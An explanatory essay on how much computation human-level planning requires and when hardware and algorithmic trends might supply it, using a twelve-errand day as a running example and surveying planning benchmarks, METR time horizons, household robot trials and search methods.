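# How much computation human-level planning takes, and when hardware trends could supply it

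## The calculation and its terms

Planning is working out what to do before doing it, as people do when they arrange a trip, choose between two jobs, or fit a list of errands into an afternoon. Computers have planned very well in chess for decades, but an ordinary day lacks the fixed rules and small board of chess. Could a machine plan an ordinary day as well as a person does, and if not, is the reason a lack of computing power?

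To predict when machines could have enough computation for human-level planning, forecasters estimate how much everyday planning takes, compare that with what affordable machines supply, and use how fast hardware and algorithms are improving to work out when the supply will catch up. The arithmetic is short. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the quantities and in one large assumption, that more computation would bring machine planning up to human level.

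### Planning a day with twelve errands

For *Cognitive Processes in Planning* (1978), Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, at the American research institute RAND, gave people a map of an imaginary town and a list of errands, and recorded them thinking aloud as they planned the day. One subject, a college graduate, had to start from a health club at 11:00 and collect a car by 5:30. The list had twelve errands, counting the car and a film with three possible starting times. The others included getting medicine for the dog, a fan belt for the refrigerator, flowers for someone in hospital and fresh vegetables, and having lunch with a friend.

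A simpler version of that day makes a good test case: a person has twelve errands and one day, and has to put the errands in order. (The RAND subjects also had to decide which errands to do at all, how long to spend on each and which streets to take, so the ordering problem understates the real one.)

In this calculation, *planning* means choosing actions by predicting and comparing the consequences of different courses of action. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the psychological research by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that the planner selects the action with the highest expected value. A *scenario* is one possible course of action together with its predicted consequences. "Florist, vet, newsstand, then lunch at noon, and the cinema at 2:35 with 25 minutes to kill" is part of a scenario. *Scenario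 search* is generating and evaluating scenarios to choose a course of action.

The number of possible scenarios depends on the branching factor and the planning depth. The *branching factor* is the number of options at each step of a plan. With twelve errands, it starts at twelve and falls by one with each errand picked. The *planning depth* is the number of steps ahead that a search covers. Someone who works out the whole day before leaving the house plans to a depth of twelve, while someone who settles only the next three stops plans to a depth of three. If the branching factor stays at K for N steps, there are K^N possible sequences, as Kuperwajs and colleagues point out. Three options at each step give 81 sequences over four steps and 6,561 over eight. Even with a shrinking branching factor, the twelve errands can be done in nearly half a billion different orders.

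The last term is *world model*, which means whatever a planner uses to predict the results of an action. The RAND subject used one to decide when to visit the grocery. He first put it second on his route because it was close. Then he noticed that he would be carrying vegetables around all day and that they would rot, so he moved the grocery towards the end. Hours later in the imagined day, he had time to spare before the film, reflected that vegetables do not perish the way ice cream does, and moved the grocery again. None of this information was on the map. A planner without it could compare all half a billion orders and still choose one that ends in spoiled food, because a larger search does not correct a wrong prediction.

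Scenario search is not a literal account of this man's thinking. He never listed possible orders for his errands and compared them. He headed southeast, noticed a cluster of errands in the northwest, changed his mind, changed it back, and picked up a gardening magazine because the newsstand was on the way. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this planning "opportunistic", and they chose his transcript as representative of thirty that they collected from five people. Still, Kuperwajs and colleagues report that search through a tree of possible actions has become the dominant framework for modelling human planning, and it is practical for forecasters because scenarios can be counted.

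### Units, and two kinds of computation

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them ("floating-point" numbers). Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as examples. FLOP measures an amount of work, and *FLOP/s* measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine performs each second. People often write "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for either, so it helps to check which one a figure refers to. A job of 10^15 FLOP (one petaFLOP) takes a machine running at 10^12 FLOP/s a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes.

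Older estimates use *MIPS*, millions of computer instructions per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who did much of the early work on matching computers to brains in this unit, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line in live video and that 10,000 MIPS is enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because one instruction may do an addition or merely move a number, and on modern chips a single instruction can carry out many arithmetic operations. Treating one instruction as one FLOP is accurate enough for comparing quantities that differ by factors of a thousand, but too rough for most other purposes.

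*Training compute* is the computation that developers use once to produce a model. It is usually measured as the FLOP it takes to train the final version of a system, excluding failed runs and experiments. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this measure. *Test-time compute* is the computation that the trained system uses on each problem. In the errands example, the planner's general knowledge of shops, traffic and vegetables comes from training compute, while test-time compute is used to plan a particular Tuesday's errands.

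The calculation concerns test-time compute, meaning how much work goes into one decision and how fast a machine must run to finish in time. It doesn't cover training, but a machine fast enough to run a good planner is no use if nobody can afford to train one. In the 1990s, Moravec pictured training and running planners on separate machines. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit inside a robot, would do the training once and copy the results into robots with modest processors.

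The two kinds of computation can also substitute for each other, which makes it hard to give a single figure for how much planning requires. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is the standard example. As Kuperwajs and colleagues describe it, AlphaGo searched ahead using neural networks that had learned from human experts' play, and those networks both proposed moves and judged positions. Training therefore reduced the amount of searching AlphaGo had to do. Someone who has lived in a town for twenty years similarly dismisses most routes without thinking about them.

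### What one decision requires

The requirement formula is a single multiplication:

computation per decision = scenarios evaluated × computation per scenario

Dividing the result by the time allowed gives the speed that the machine needs:

required speed = computation per decision ÷ time allowed

The round numbers here illustrate the calculation and are not estimates. Suppose a planner evaluates a million scenarios for the twelve errands, and that predicting and judging one complete day takes 10^9 FLOP. The decision then takes 10^15 FLOP. If the person wants an answer in a hundred seconds, the machine must run at 10^13 FLOP/s. If the person can wait ten thousand seconds, a little under three hours, 10^11 FLOP/s is enough.

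A tenfold change in any of the three inputs changes the result tenfold, and the estimator must choose how to set each one. The first is the number of scenarios the planner evaluates, which can be a tiny fraction of the number possible. The second is the computation per scenario, which depends on the world model. Looking up a walking time in a table takes almost no computation, whereas a large neural network that predicts how a friend will react to being asked to move lunch could need a great deal, and a scenario with twelve steps may use it twelve times or more. The third is the time allowed. A person may take ten minutes to plan the day's errands but only a few seconds to decide whether to cross the road now, and a machine fast enough for the first task may be far too slow for the second.

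### From a gap to a date

If the required speed exceeds the speed available at an acceptable price, the remaining task is to work out how long growth will take to close the gap. Two trends help. Hardware gets faster for the money, and algorithms get more efficient, so that the same result takes fewer operations. A *doubling time* is the time in which a growing quantity doubles, and the date formula uses one for each trend:

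years to wait = log2(required speed ÷ available speed) ÷ (1/hardware doubling time + 1/algorithmic doubling time)

The numerator, the base-2 logarithm of the gap, is the number of doublings still needed. The denominator is the number of doublings per year. Suppose a machine supplies 10^10 FLOP/s and the errands require 10^13. The gap is a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. If hardware doubles every two years and algorithms don't improve, the wait is about 20 years.

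If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every two years, each trend contributes half a doubling a year, for a total of one doubling a year, and the wait falls to ten years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year instead, the total is one and a half doublings a year and the wait is a little under seven years. It is an easy mistake to add the doubling times instead of the rates. If the requirement is already below what machines supply, the logarithm is negative and the formula gives a date in the past.

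Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, the date is fairly insensitive to errors in the gap's size. If the estimated requirement is ten times too low, the date shifts by only 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years at one doubling every two years. The date is much more sensitive to the doubling times, because halving both of them halves the wait.

The formula tracks *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea through training. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute, adopting it is equivalent to keeping the old method and tripling the compute. The requirement must therefore stay fixed in terms of the reference year's algorithms. If a forecaster also lowers it because methods will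 improve, the same improvement is counted twice, since effective compute already includes it.

Epoch AI built a forecasting model with the same structure in 2023. It multiplied projected spending by the computation a dollar buys to get physical FLOP, multiplied that by algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compared the result with a requirement, year by year. The requirement was for training a "transformative" system, one whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the model's figures do not apply to the computation needed to plan a day at test time. Epoch AI also used probability distributions where the formula above has single numbers, and let growth level off as it approached limits. The model would reduce to the formula above if every rate were known and constant, but none of them is.

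One weakness of effective compute is that a single multiplier cannot always describe an algorithmic gain. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from running the same algorithms at a larger scale.

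The formula also treats its two trends as independent, which they probably are not. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of experimental compute, the computation researchers use to run experiments. In that model, a slowdown in computing supply eventually slows algorithmic progress too, which lengthens the wait by more than the hardware term alone would suggest.

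Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, partly because developers buy more chips and train for longer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. These figures are all for training, and the compute needed to evaluate a scenario may not be falling as fast.

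### The assumption underneath

The date formula gives a sensible answer only if computation is the obstacle. Moravec (1998) thought it was, and argued in *Power and Presence* that faster computers set the pace at which machines become intelligent. The 2025 model of compute slowdowns reflects a similar view. It measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long a skilled human would take. The model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

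John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took nearly the opposite view. In *What is artificial intelligence?* (McCarthy 2007), he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. If he was right, putting the true requirement into the formula would have given a date in the 1970s, but the computers of that time still would not have planned at a human level, because nobody knew how to program them to.

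Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* replies to this kind of argument. He allowed that it can seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, and making sense of it means weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses. His reply is strong for vision but weaker for the errands, because putting twelve stops in order is reasoning, where he conceded that the argument can seem plausible. His position is still plausible for the errands because planning them also takes a world model. Knowing how long lunch with a particular friend tends to run, or what a warm afternoon does to lettuce, takes a great deal of experience, and a machine that learns such things from data needs training compute to do so. A forecaster who uses the formula provisionally assumes that Moravec was right about planning as well as sight, and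 any date it produces depends on that assumption.

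## Deciding what counts as human-level planning

The date formula requires a speed, which depends on the task, and "planning as well as a person" doesn't specify a task. Language models have solved more logic puzzles than specialised planning software, but in a test of holiday planning they went over budget most of the time. A forecaster will therefore put human-level planning in the past if the target is solving those puzzles, but probably not if it is planning holidays.

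The most obvious choice is the domain, because puzzles, office work and household chores need different world models. The rules of a puzzle fit on a page, but office work requires understanding what colleagues mean in their emails, and household chores require predicting how objects such as towels move and fold.

Length is harder to define, because a plan's length can be measured in more than one way. The day of errands has twelve steps and lasts six and a half hours, but a person might plan it in ten minutes. A forecast based on how long the plan lasts would therefore use a very different number from one based on how long a person takes to make it.

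A definition of human-level planning also needs a standard for reliability. If a planner handles each errand correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all twelve of a day's errands right on only 54% of days. To do so on 95% of days, it would have to handle each errand correctly about 99.6% of the time. People make mistakes too, so the standard for human level is the human error rate, which has to be measured.

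A forecaster also has to decide whether the planner must notice when a plan fails and revise it. A program that only has to print a route at 11:00 has an easier job than one that must also move six other stops when it learns at noon that the vet has closed early.

### The errands and the job offer

Because the errands are given as a list, we could count nearly half a billion possible orders for them without knowing anything about the town.

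Suppose that a company in another city offers someone a job and wants an answer in a week. She could accept or decline, but she could also ask for more money, ask to start in the autumn, offer to work from home three days a week, rent out her flat for a year in case she hates the place, or show the offer to her present employer. She has to think of these options herself, along with the possible consequences, such as the effect on her partner's career, being further from a father who lives ten minutes away and is getting frail, and the chance that the new company folds. Until she has thought of these things, there is no branching factor to put into K^N, and the quality of her decision may depend more on thinking of the autumn start than on comparing a large number of scenarios.

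Scoring is harder too. A tester can check an errand plan with a map and a clock, but if she turns the job down, nobody finds out how it would have gone. A test would therefore have to rely on judges, such as experienced people who compare a machine's advice with a person's without knowing which is which.

The closest evidence on such open-ended tasks comes from research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the newest evaluations from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.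 Inventing a useful evaluation resembles thinking of an option that nobody listed, but it is specialist work, and most people who can weigh up a job offer couldn't do it either.

### Problems with exact rules

Planning researchers have long used problems in which every action has exact preconditions and effects. The standard example is Blocksworld, where the planner has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving one block at a time and only if nothing sits on top of it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that this simple game was hard for language models because the planner has to track the blocks' positions over many dependent steps, and recover when one move makes a later, necessary move impossible.

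Early language models did poorly on PlanBench, a widely used set of these problems, but some newer ones do well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the tasks from four PlanBench collections without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but it solved every task in three of the collections and over 90% of the fourth using a pipeline built on PDDL, the usual formal language for describing planning problems.

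PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a harder test, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and some tasks need plans of more than a thousand steps. Each language model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but no tools. A validation program checked every plan. For comparison, three conventional planning programs, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task.

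The researchers then replaced all the meaningful names with random strings to test whether the models were relying on words like "truck" and "package". Conventional planners don't use the meanings of names, so their scores stay the same.

| Planner | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
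| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the eight domains even with the names scrambled, so memory of similar problems may have helped it there. In the four it never recognised, it lost only seven tasks in total. Its lead is also uneven, since it solved only 16 of the 45 tasks in Rovers, a domain about logistics and managing resources, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

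This is strong evidence that language models can now plan in a formal sense, though they use far more computation than the conventional programs. It is weaker evidence that they plan well, because any valid plan counted. An order for the errands that crosses town nine times would count as much as the best one. Corrêa and colleagues compared the models only with software, but few people could work out a thousand-step plan without a mistake, so machines have very likely already passed human level on this target.

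GPT-6 Astra falls short of people on some planning puzzles. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning in topological space, which is roughly about what connects to what and what encloses what. Astra had the best overall planning score, 49.80%. On the easy level, where the benchmark has human results, Astra scored 81.87% on planning and people scored 99.87%.

### Trips and tools

Travel tests are closer to the errands. In TravelPlanner, the best-known of them, an agent looks things up in six travel databases and writes an itinerary for several days. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. *TREK* (2026) cites this figure in its survey of travel benchmarks. The scoring was strict, which matters because people still quote the figure even though it is out of date.

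*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes the final pass rate as the share of plans that meet every commonsense constraint and every explicit demand of the traveller, and the micro pass rate as the share of individual constraints met. An agent whose every plan meets nineteen constraints out of twenty would score 95% on the micro rate and zero on the final rate. Both measures are fair, but the final rate matters more to a traveller because a single failure, such as a night without a hotel, can spoil a plan.

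Language models still make basic mistakes in newer travel-planning tests. In *TravelEval* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet performed best overall among the language models but kept to the budget in only 31.10% of its plans. GPT-4o did so in 38.26%, and the two baseline methods in 62.73% and 92.17%. Keeping to a budget involves adding up prices, which most people don't find the difficult part of planning a holiday. Both models were behind the frontier when these results came out, and newer ones may do better.

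*Trip+* (2026) comes closer to testing replanning, because the traveller's wishes and circumstances change during the conversation. Models made mistakes in deciding whether to plan, ask a question or say that the request was impossible, and they often lost track of the traveller's earlier requests. The errands would go wrong in the same way if a friend moved lunch to one o'clock and the planner forgot the dog's medicine while rearranging the afternoon.

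Office work often also requires finding out what actions are possible. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) has agents search a large collection of software tools for the ones a task needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.06% accuracy, taking about 20 turns, and most other models scored under 60%.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a popular way to put tasks of very different lengths on one scale. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the AI usually finishes faster.

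METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where nobody has finished. It then runs the AI system on each task several times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally it fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula, which simplifies to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

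Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and about a tenth when β is 0.6. The gap is large because the curves are shallow, and they are shallow partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a two-minute task, so when the model does fail one, the fit can account for it only by flattening the whole curve. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

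METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. An analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to a little over two hours. So the gap between the two measures comes partly from real unreliability and partly from the choice of curve.

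A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed on another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from one attempt to the next. For someone delegating errands, this is better than a 50% chance on every errand, provided they can learn which ones the machine always gets wrong.

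In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and long tasks are scarce. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them last eight hours or longer, up from 14, and none is longer than 30 hours. Most of these long tasks have no human timings, and METR's analysis suggests that about a fifth of its length estimates are off by more than a factor of four.

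With so few tasks, each one can strongly affect the result. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to about seven, mostly because that removed a few machine-learning problems on which it had done very well. Before the notice, *How to game the METR plot* had pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which included the horizons of the leading models of 2025, and that a company could unintentionally train towards those tasks' published topics.

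The 16-hour limit applies to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This account is second-hand, so the figure needs some caution until it is checked against METR's own results and error bars.

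### What the time horizon leaves out

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on looking at a screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

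The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and involve no conversation with a person. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. Some jobs are also worth handing over to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't yet measure horizons at that success rate. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

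Even for software, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A model therefore progresses from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

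The most important limitation for this calculation is that a time horizon measures the length of a task, not its planning depth, so it can't serve as the depth in K^N. METR does exclude some tasks that are long only because they repeat, since it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Someone could spend eight hours on that and never look more than two steps ahead. The errands take only ten minutes of thought, but that thought may reach twelve steps ahead.

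Long tasks require persistence and recovery from mistakes, which matter in everyday planning. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. A rising time horizon is good evidence that agents have become better at stringing actions together, at least for software.

### Chores in real homes

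Household robots have to replan without being asked when things fall on the floor. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, the neural network that runs its humanoid robot. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot was tested in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that were not used in its training. Its chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed. Figure says that the robot could recover from mistakes without direct human help.

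Figure's model completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a comparable model that wasn't pretrained on the company's recordings of human behaviour. A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole chore, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure reported these results itself, and no independent researchers have reviewed them. The results also depend on dexterity as well as planning. A robot with a good plan may still fail to make a bed because it grips the sheet poorly, so the calculation can't use the 56% as a planning score.

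Other companies describe longer sequences of chores, with less detail about failures. Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the SeeLight S1 served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan, and that the first 100 robots have gone into household testing. UniX AI says its Panther robot has woken people, made beds, prepared breakfast and cleaned in ordinary homes without staging, according to R&D World's *UniX AI's new robot can tackle your household chores*. Neither account gives a success rate. 1X lets owners of its NEO robot book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks, which suggests the company doesn't expect the robot to do every task alone.

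Some of the difficulty is memory. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics gives the example of a robot carrying a plate from the table to the dishwasher. The robot has to remember where the dishwasher is after it leaves the camera's view, and many current systems remember too little for tasks that span several rooms. A five-year-old could state the plan, which has perhaps four steps.

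### Writing the target down

A target is precise enough to forecast when two people could run the test separately and agree on whether a machine had passed. That usually means stating:

- what the planner knows at the start, and whether it receives the options or has to think of them
- how many steps the plan has, how long it takes to carry out, and how long the planner may think
- what counts as success, and whether a valid plan is enough or it also has to be a good one
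- which people set the human standard, and whether they have the same information and time
- how often the whole plan has to succeed
- what goes wrong along the way, and how quickly the planner must respond

For the errands, using numbers chosen only for illustration, the planner could be given a map, the opening hours, a list of twelve errands and a hundred seconds to plan the day. To meet the target over a hundred test days, it must finish all twelve errands on at least as many days as local residents do with the same information and thinking time, and travel no further on average. On half of those days, one shop turns out to be shut, and the planner has ten seconds to revise the route.

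## Counting the scenarios in an everyday decision

Depending on how it searches, the planner can evaluate anywhere from a few dozen to nearly half a billion scenarios for the twelve errands. The larger number is about ten million times the smaller, which is 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, using the wrong number would move the forecast date by about 46 years.

### Trying everything

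The simplest planner tries every sequence. If all twelve errands stayed available at each of the twelve steps, there would be K^N = 12^12, or about 8.9 trillion, sequences. Most of them repeat some errands and omit others. If each errand can happen only once, the number falls to 12! (12 × 11 × 10 × ... × 1), or 479,001,600.

Going from twelve errands to fifteen multiplies the number of possible orders by 13 × 14 × 15, or 2,730. A machine that checked a million orders a second would take eight minutes to check every order of twelve errands, 15 days for fifteen errands, and about 77,000 years for twenty.

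These figures treat an errand as a single step, but a trip to the florist consists of many smaller actions. In *Life* (Russell, 2012), a talk to planning researchers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that a 100-year life contains 20 trillion such actions, multiplying its length in seconds by 640 muscles and ten commands per muscle per second. At the same rate, the six and a half hours of errands contain about 150 million muscle commands. If each command were only a choice between tensing a muscle and leaving it alone, the number of possible days would have 45 million digits.

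Faster computers would make almost no difference at this level of detail. Milan (2024), in *Combinatorial math and the impossibility of rationality*, quotes a thought experiment from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in existence, spends a year listing all possible sequences of English words and gets only as far as sequences of eleven words.

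People avoid the problem by planning in much larger steps. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Stuart Russell used the example of someone who decides to do a PhD. The decision commits her to about a trillion muscle movements over five years, including every keystroke of the thesis, but she doesn't plan any of them when she applies. A forecaster therefore has to choose the size of a step before counting anything. For the errands, "go to the florist" is a sensible step, because a person can usually leave the walking to habit.

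### Splitting the day into areas

Most people would also group the errands. Suppose the town has three areas with four errands in each. The errands within an area can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, and the areas in 3! = 6 ways. A planner who deals with each area separately makes 3 × 24 + 6 = 78 evaluations, 72 of which cover only four stops instead of a whole day.

Grouping the errands by area takes far fewer evaluations, but the planner may miss the best order. Grouping excludes every order that leaves an area and returns to it later, which is all but one in 5,775. If the vet and the grocery are in the same area and the vet closes at noon, going there twice may well be better than carrying vegetables around all afternoon. The 78 evaluations may also miss the best of the 82,944 orders that remain, because the best route through an area depends on where the person comes from and where she goes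 next.

Grouping works well when the groups have little effect on each other, which is common in ordinary life. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell gives the example of someone typing a paper, who doesn't have to decide at the same time whether to buy the milk or the butter first. She has to finish before the shops close, so the two activities are weakly connected.

In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf analysed how much search this kind of abstraction can save in general. Suppose, for example, that a planner has three options at each of twelve steps, which makes 531,441 sequences. If it already knows two waypoints that a good plan will reach, one after step four and one after step eight, it can search the three four-step gaps separately, a total of 3 × 81 = 243 sequences. If the plan doubles to 24 steps and the waypoints stay four steps apart, the full search grows to about 282 billion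 sequences, while the search between waypoints only doubles to 486.

The waypoints have to come from a coarser plan, which the planner can find by using an even coarser one. Korf concluded that such a hierarchy can make the search grow linearly with the length of the plan instead of exponentially. This is the best reason to think that a long plan need not take an astronomical amount of computation.

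Korf's saving depends on the coarse plan being achievable. "North-west before lunch, centre after lunch" looks fine until the planner fills in the stops and finds that the north-west takes two hours. If that happens often, the planner keeps revising the coarse plan and loses much of the saving. Planning researchers would like every coarse plan that seems to work to have a detailed version that works. In his talk, Russell called this the "Holy Grail" of one type of hierarchical planning, and quoted a 1991 warning that it is naive to expect it in general.

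His group's solution was to give the planner upper and lower limits on what each large step could achieve. For example, the north-west errands might take between 60 and 90 minutes. If the person would make lunch even after 90 minutes, the planner can keep the coarse plan. If she would be late even after 60, it can reject the plan. It has to examine individual stops only in the cases in between.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated warehouse in which a gripper had to rearrange blocks. On a task that needed a 90-step plan, ordinary search didn't finish in 10,000 seconds, and neither did hierarchical search without the descriptions of what large steps could achieve. So the hierarchy alone was not enough. The planner also needed a fairly accurate model of what the large steps could achieve, which a person gets from having run errands before.

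### Reusing results

A method called dynamic programming finds the exact best order with far less work than trying every order. Suppose a person has been to the florist and the vet and has just finished at the newsstand. She could have gone to the florist first or the vet first. The quicker route is at least as good for the rest of the day, so the planner can forget the other.

The planner applies this to every combination of finished errands and current location, beginning with single errands and adding one at a time. For each combination it stores only the quickest way of getting there. Twelve errands give 24,576 combinations. Michael Held and Richard Karp published the method in 1962. The usual formula for its work is n² × 2ⁿ steps for n errands, or 589,824 for twelve, though this overestimates the number of additions, which is about 135,000. Going from twelve errands to fifteen multiplies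 the work by 12.5, compared with 2,730 for trying every order.

Each step takes much less computation than evaluating a scenario, since it only adds a travel time to a stored total and compares the result with another total. Even at ten operations a step, a machine running at 10^10 FLOP/s would finish all 589,824 steps in under a millisecond. A forecaster who multiplied the number of steps by the computation needed to imagine a whole day would therefore greatly overestimate the requirement.

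Dynamic programming works only if the planner can ignore how the person reached her current location. It can for travel time, but if lettuce wilts after two hours in a bag, the planner also has to store how long ago she bought it. Ten possible values would make the table up to ten times larger. Tracking a friend's mood or the weight of the shopping would multiply it again, so the planner can reuse less of its earlier computation as the world model becomes more realistic.

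### Giving up early

Chess programs cut their searches in another way. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, used *alpha-beta pruning*. As Kuperwajs and colleagues explain, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes it worse than a move it has already examined, without calculating how much worse.

In a two-player game, alpha-beta pruning can at best halve the exponent, reducing K^N to roughly K^(N/2). To show that a move is bad, the program needs only one good reply to it, so in the ideal case only every other level of the search branches fully. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, which makes about 2.3 trillion sequences of eight moves. With perfect pruning, the program examines about three million. Perfect pruning requires examining the best moves first, which the program can't do reliably because finding those moves is the purpose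 of the search.

Russell wrote a chess program in 1975 that used alpha-beta pruning. He remembers that it looked eight moves ahead in three seconds of computer time, but he could still beat it.

Planning errands involves no opponent, so the halving doesn't apply. A planner can still drop a partial order of errands if it already involves more walking than the best complete order found so far. How much computation this saves depends on the map and on how soon the planner finds a good complete order.

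The planner can also look only a few stops ahead. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to choose the first three stops. Someone who compared them all, went to the first stop and then planned three stops ahead again would consider about 4,300 short sequences over the whole day. However, they could end up at the far end of town at five o'clock with the car still to collect by 5:30. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of human planning that searches to a limited depth and then uses habit, meaning values learned from past experience, to judge what comes after, which reduces this risk.

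| Method | Work for 12 errands | Work for 15 errands | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every order | 479,001,600 full orders | 1.3 trillion full orders | Nothing |
| Dynamic programming | 589,824 cheap steps | 7,372,800 cheap steps | Effects of the route taken so far |
| Three equal areas, planned separately | 78 short orders | 366 short orders | Days that return to an area, and links between areas |
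| Always go to the nearest errand | 78 comparisons | 120 comparisons | Any day that starts with a longer walk and is better overall |

### What the theory of hard problems implies

General planning is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that planning is among the hardest problems in the class, so a fast method for all planning problems would give a fast method for everything else in PSPACE. Nobody has found such a method, and few computer scientists expect to, although nobody has proved that it can't exist.

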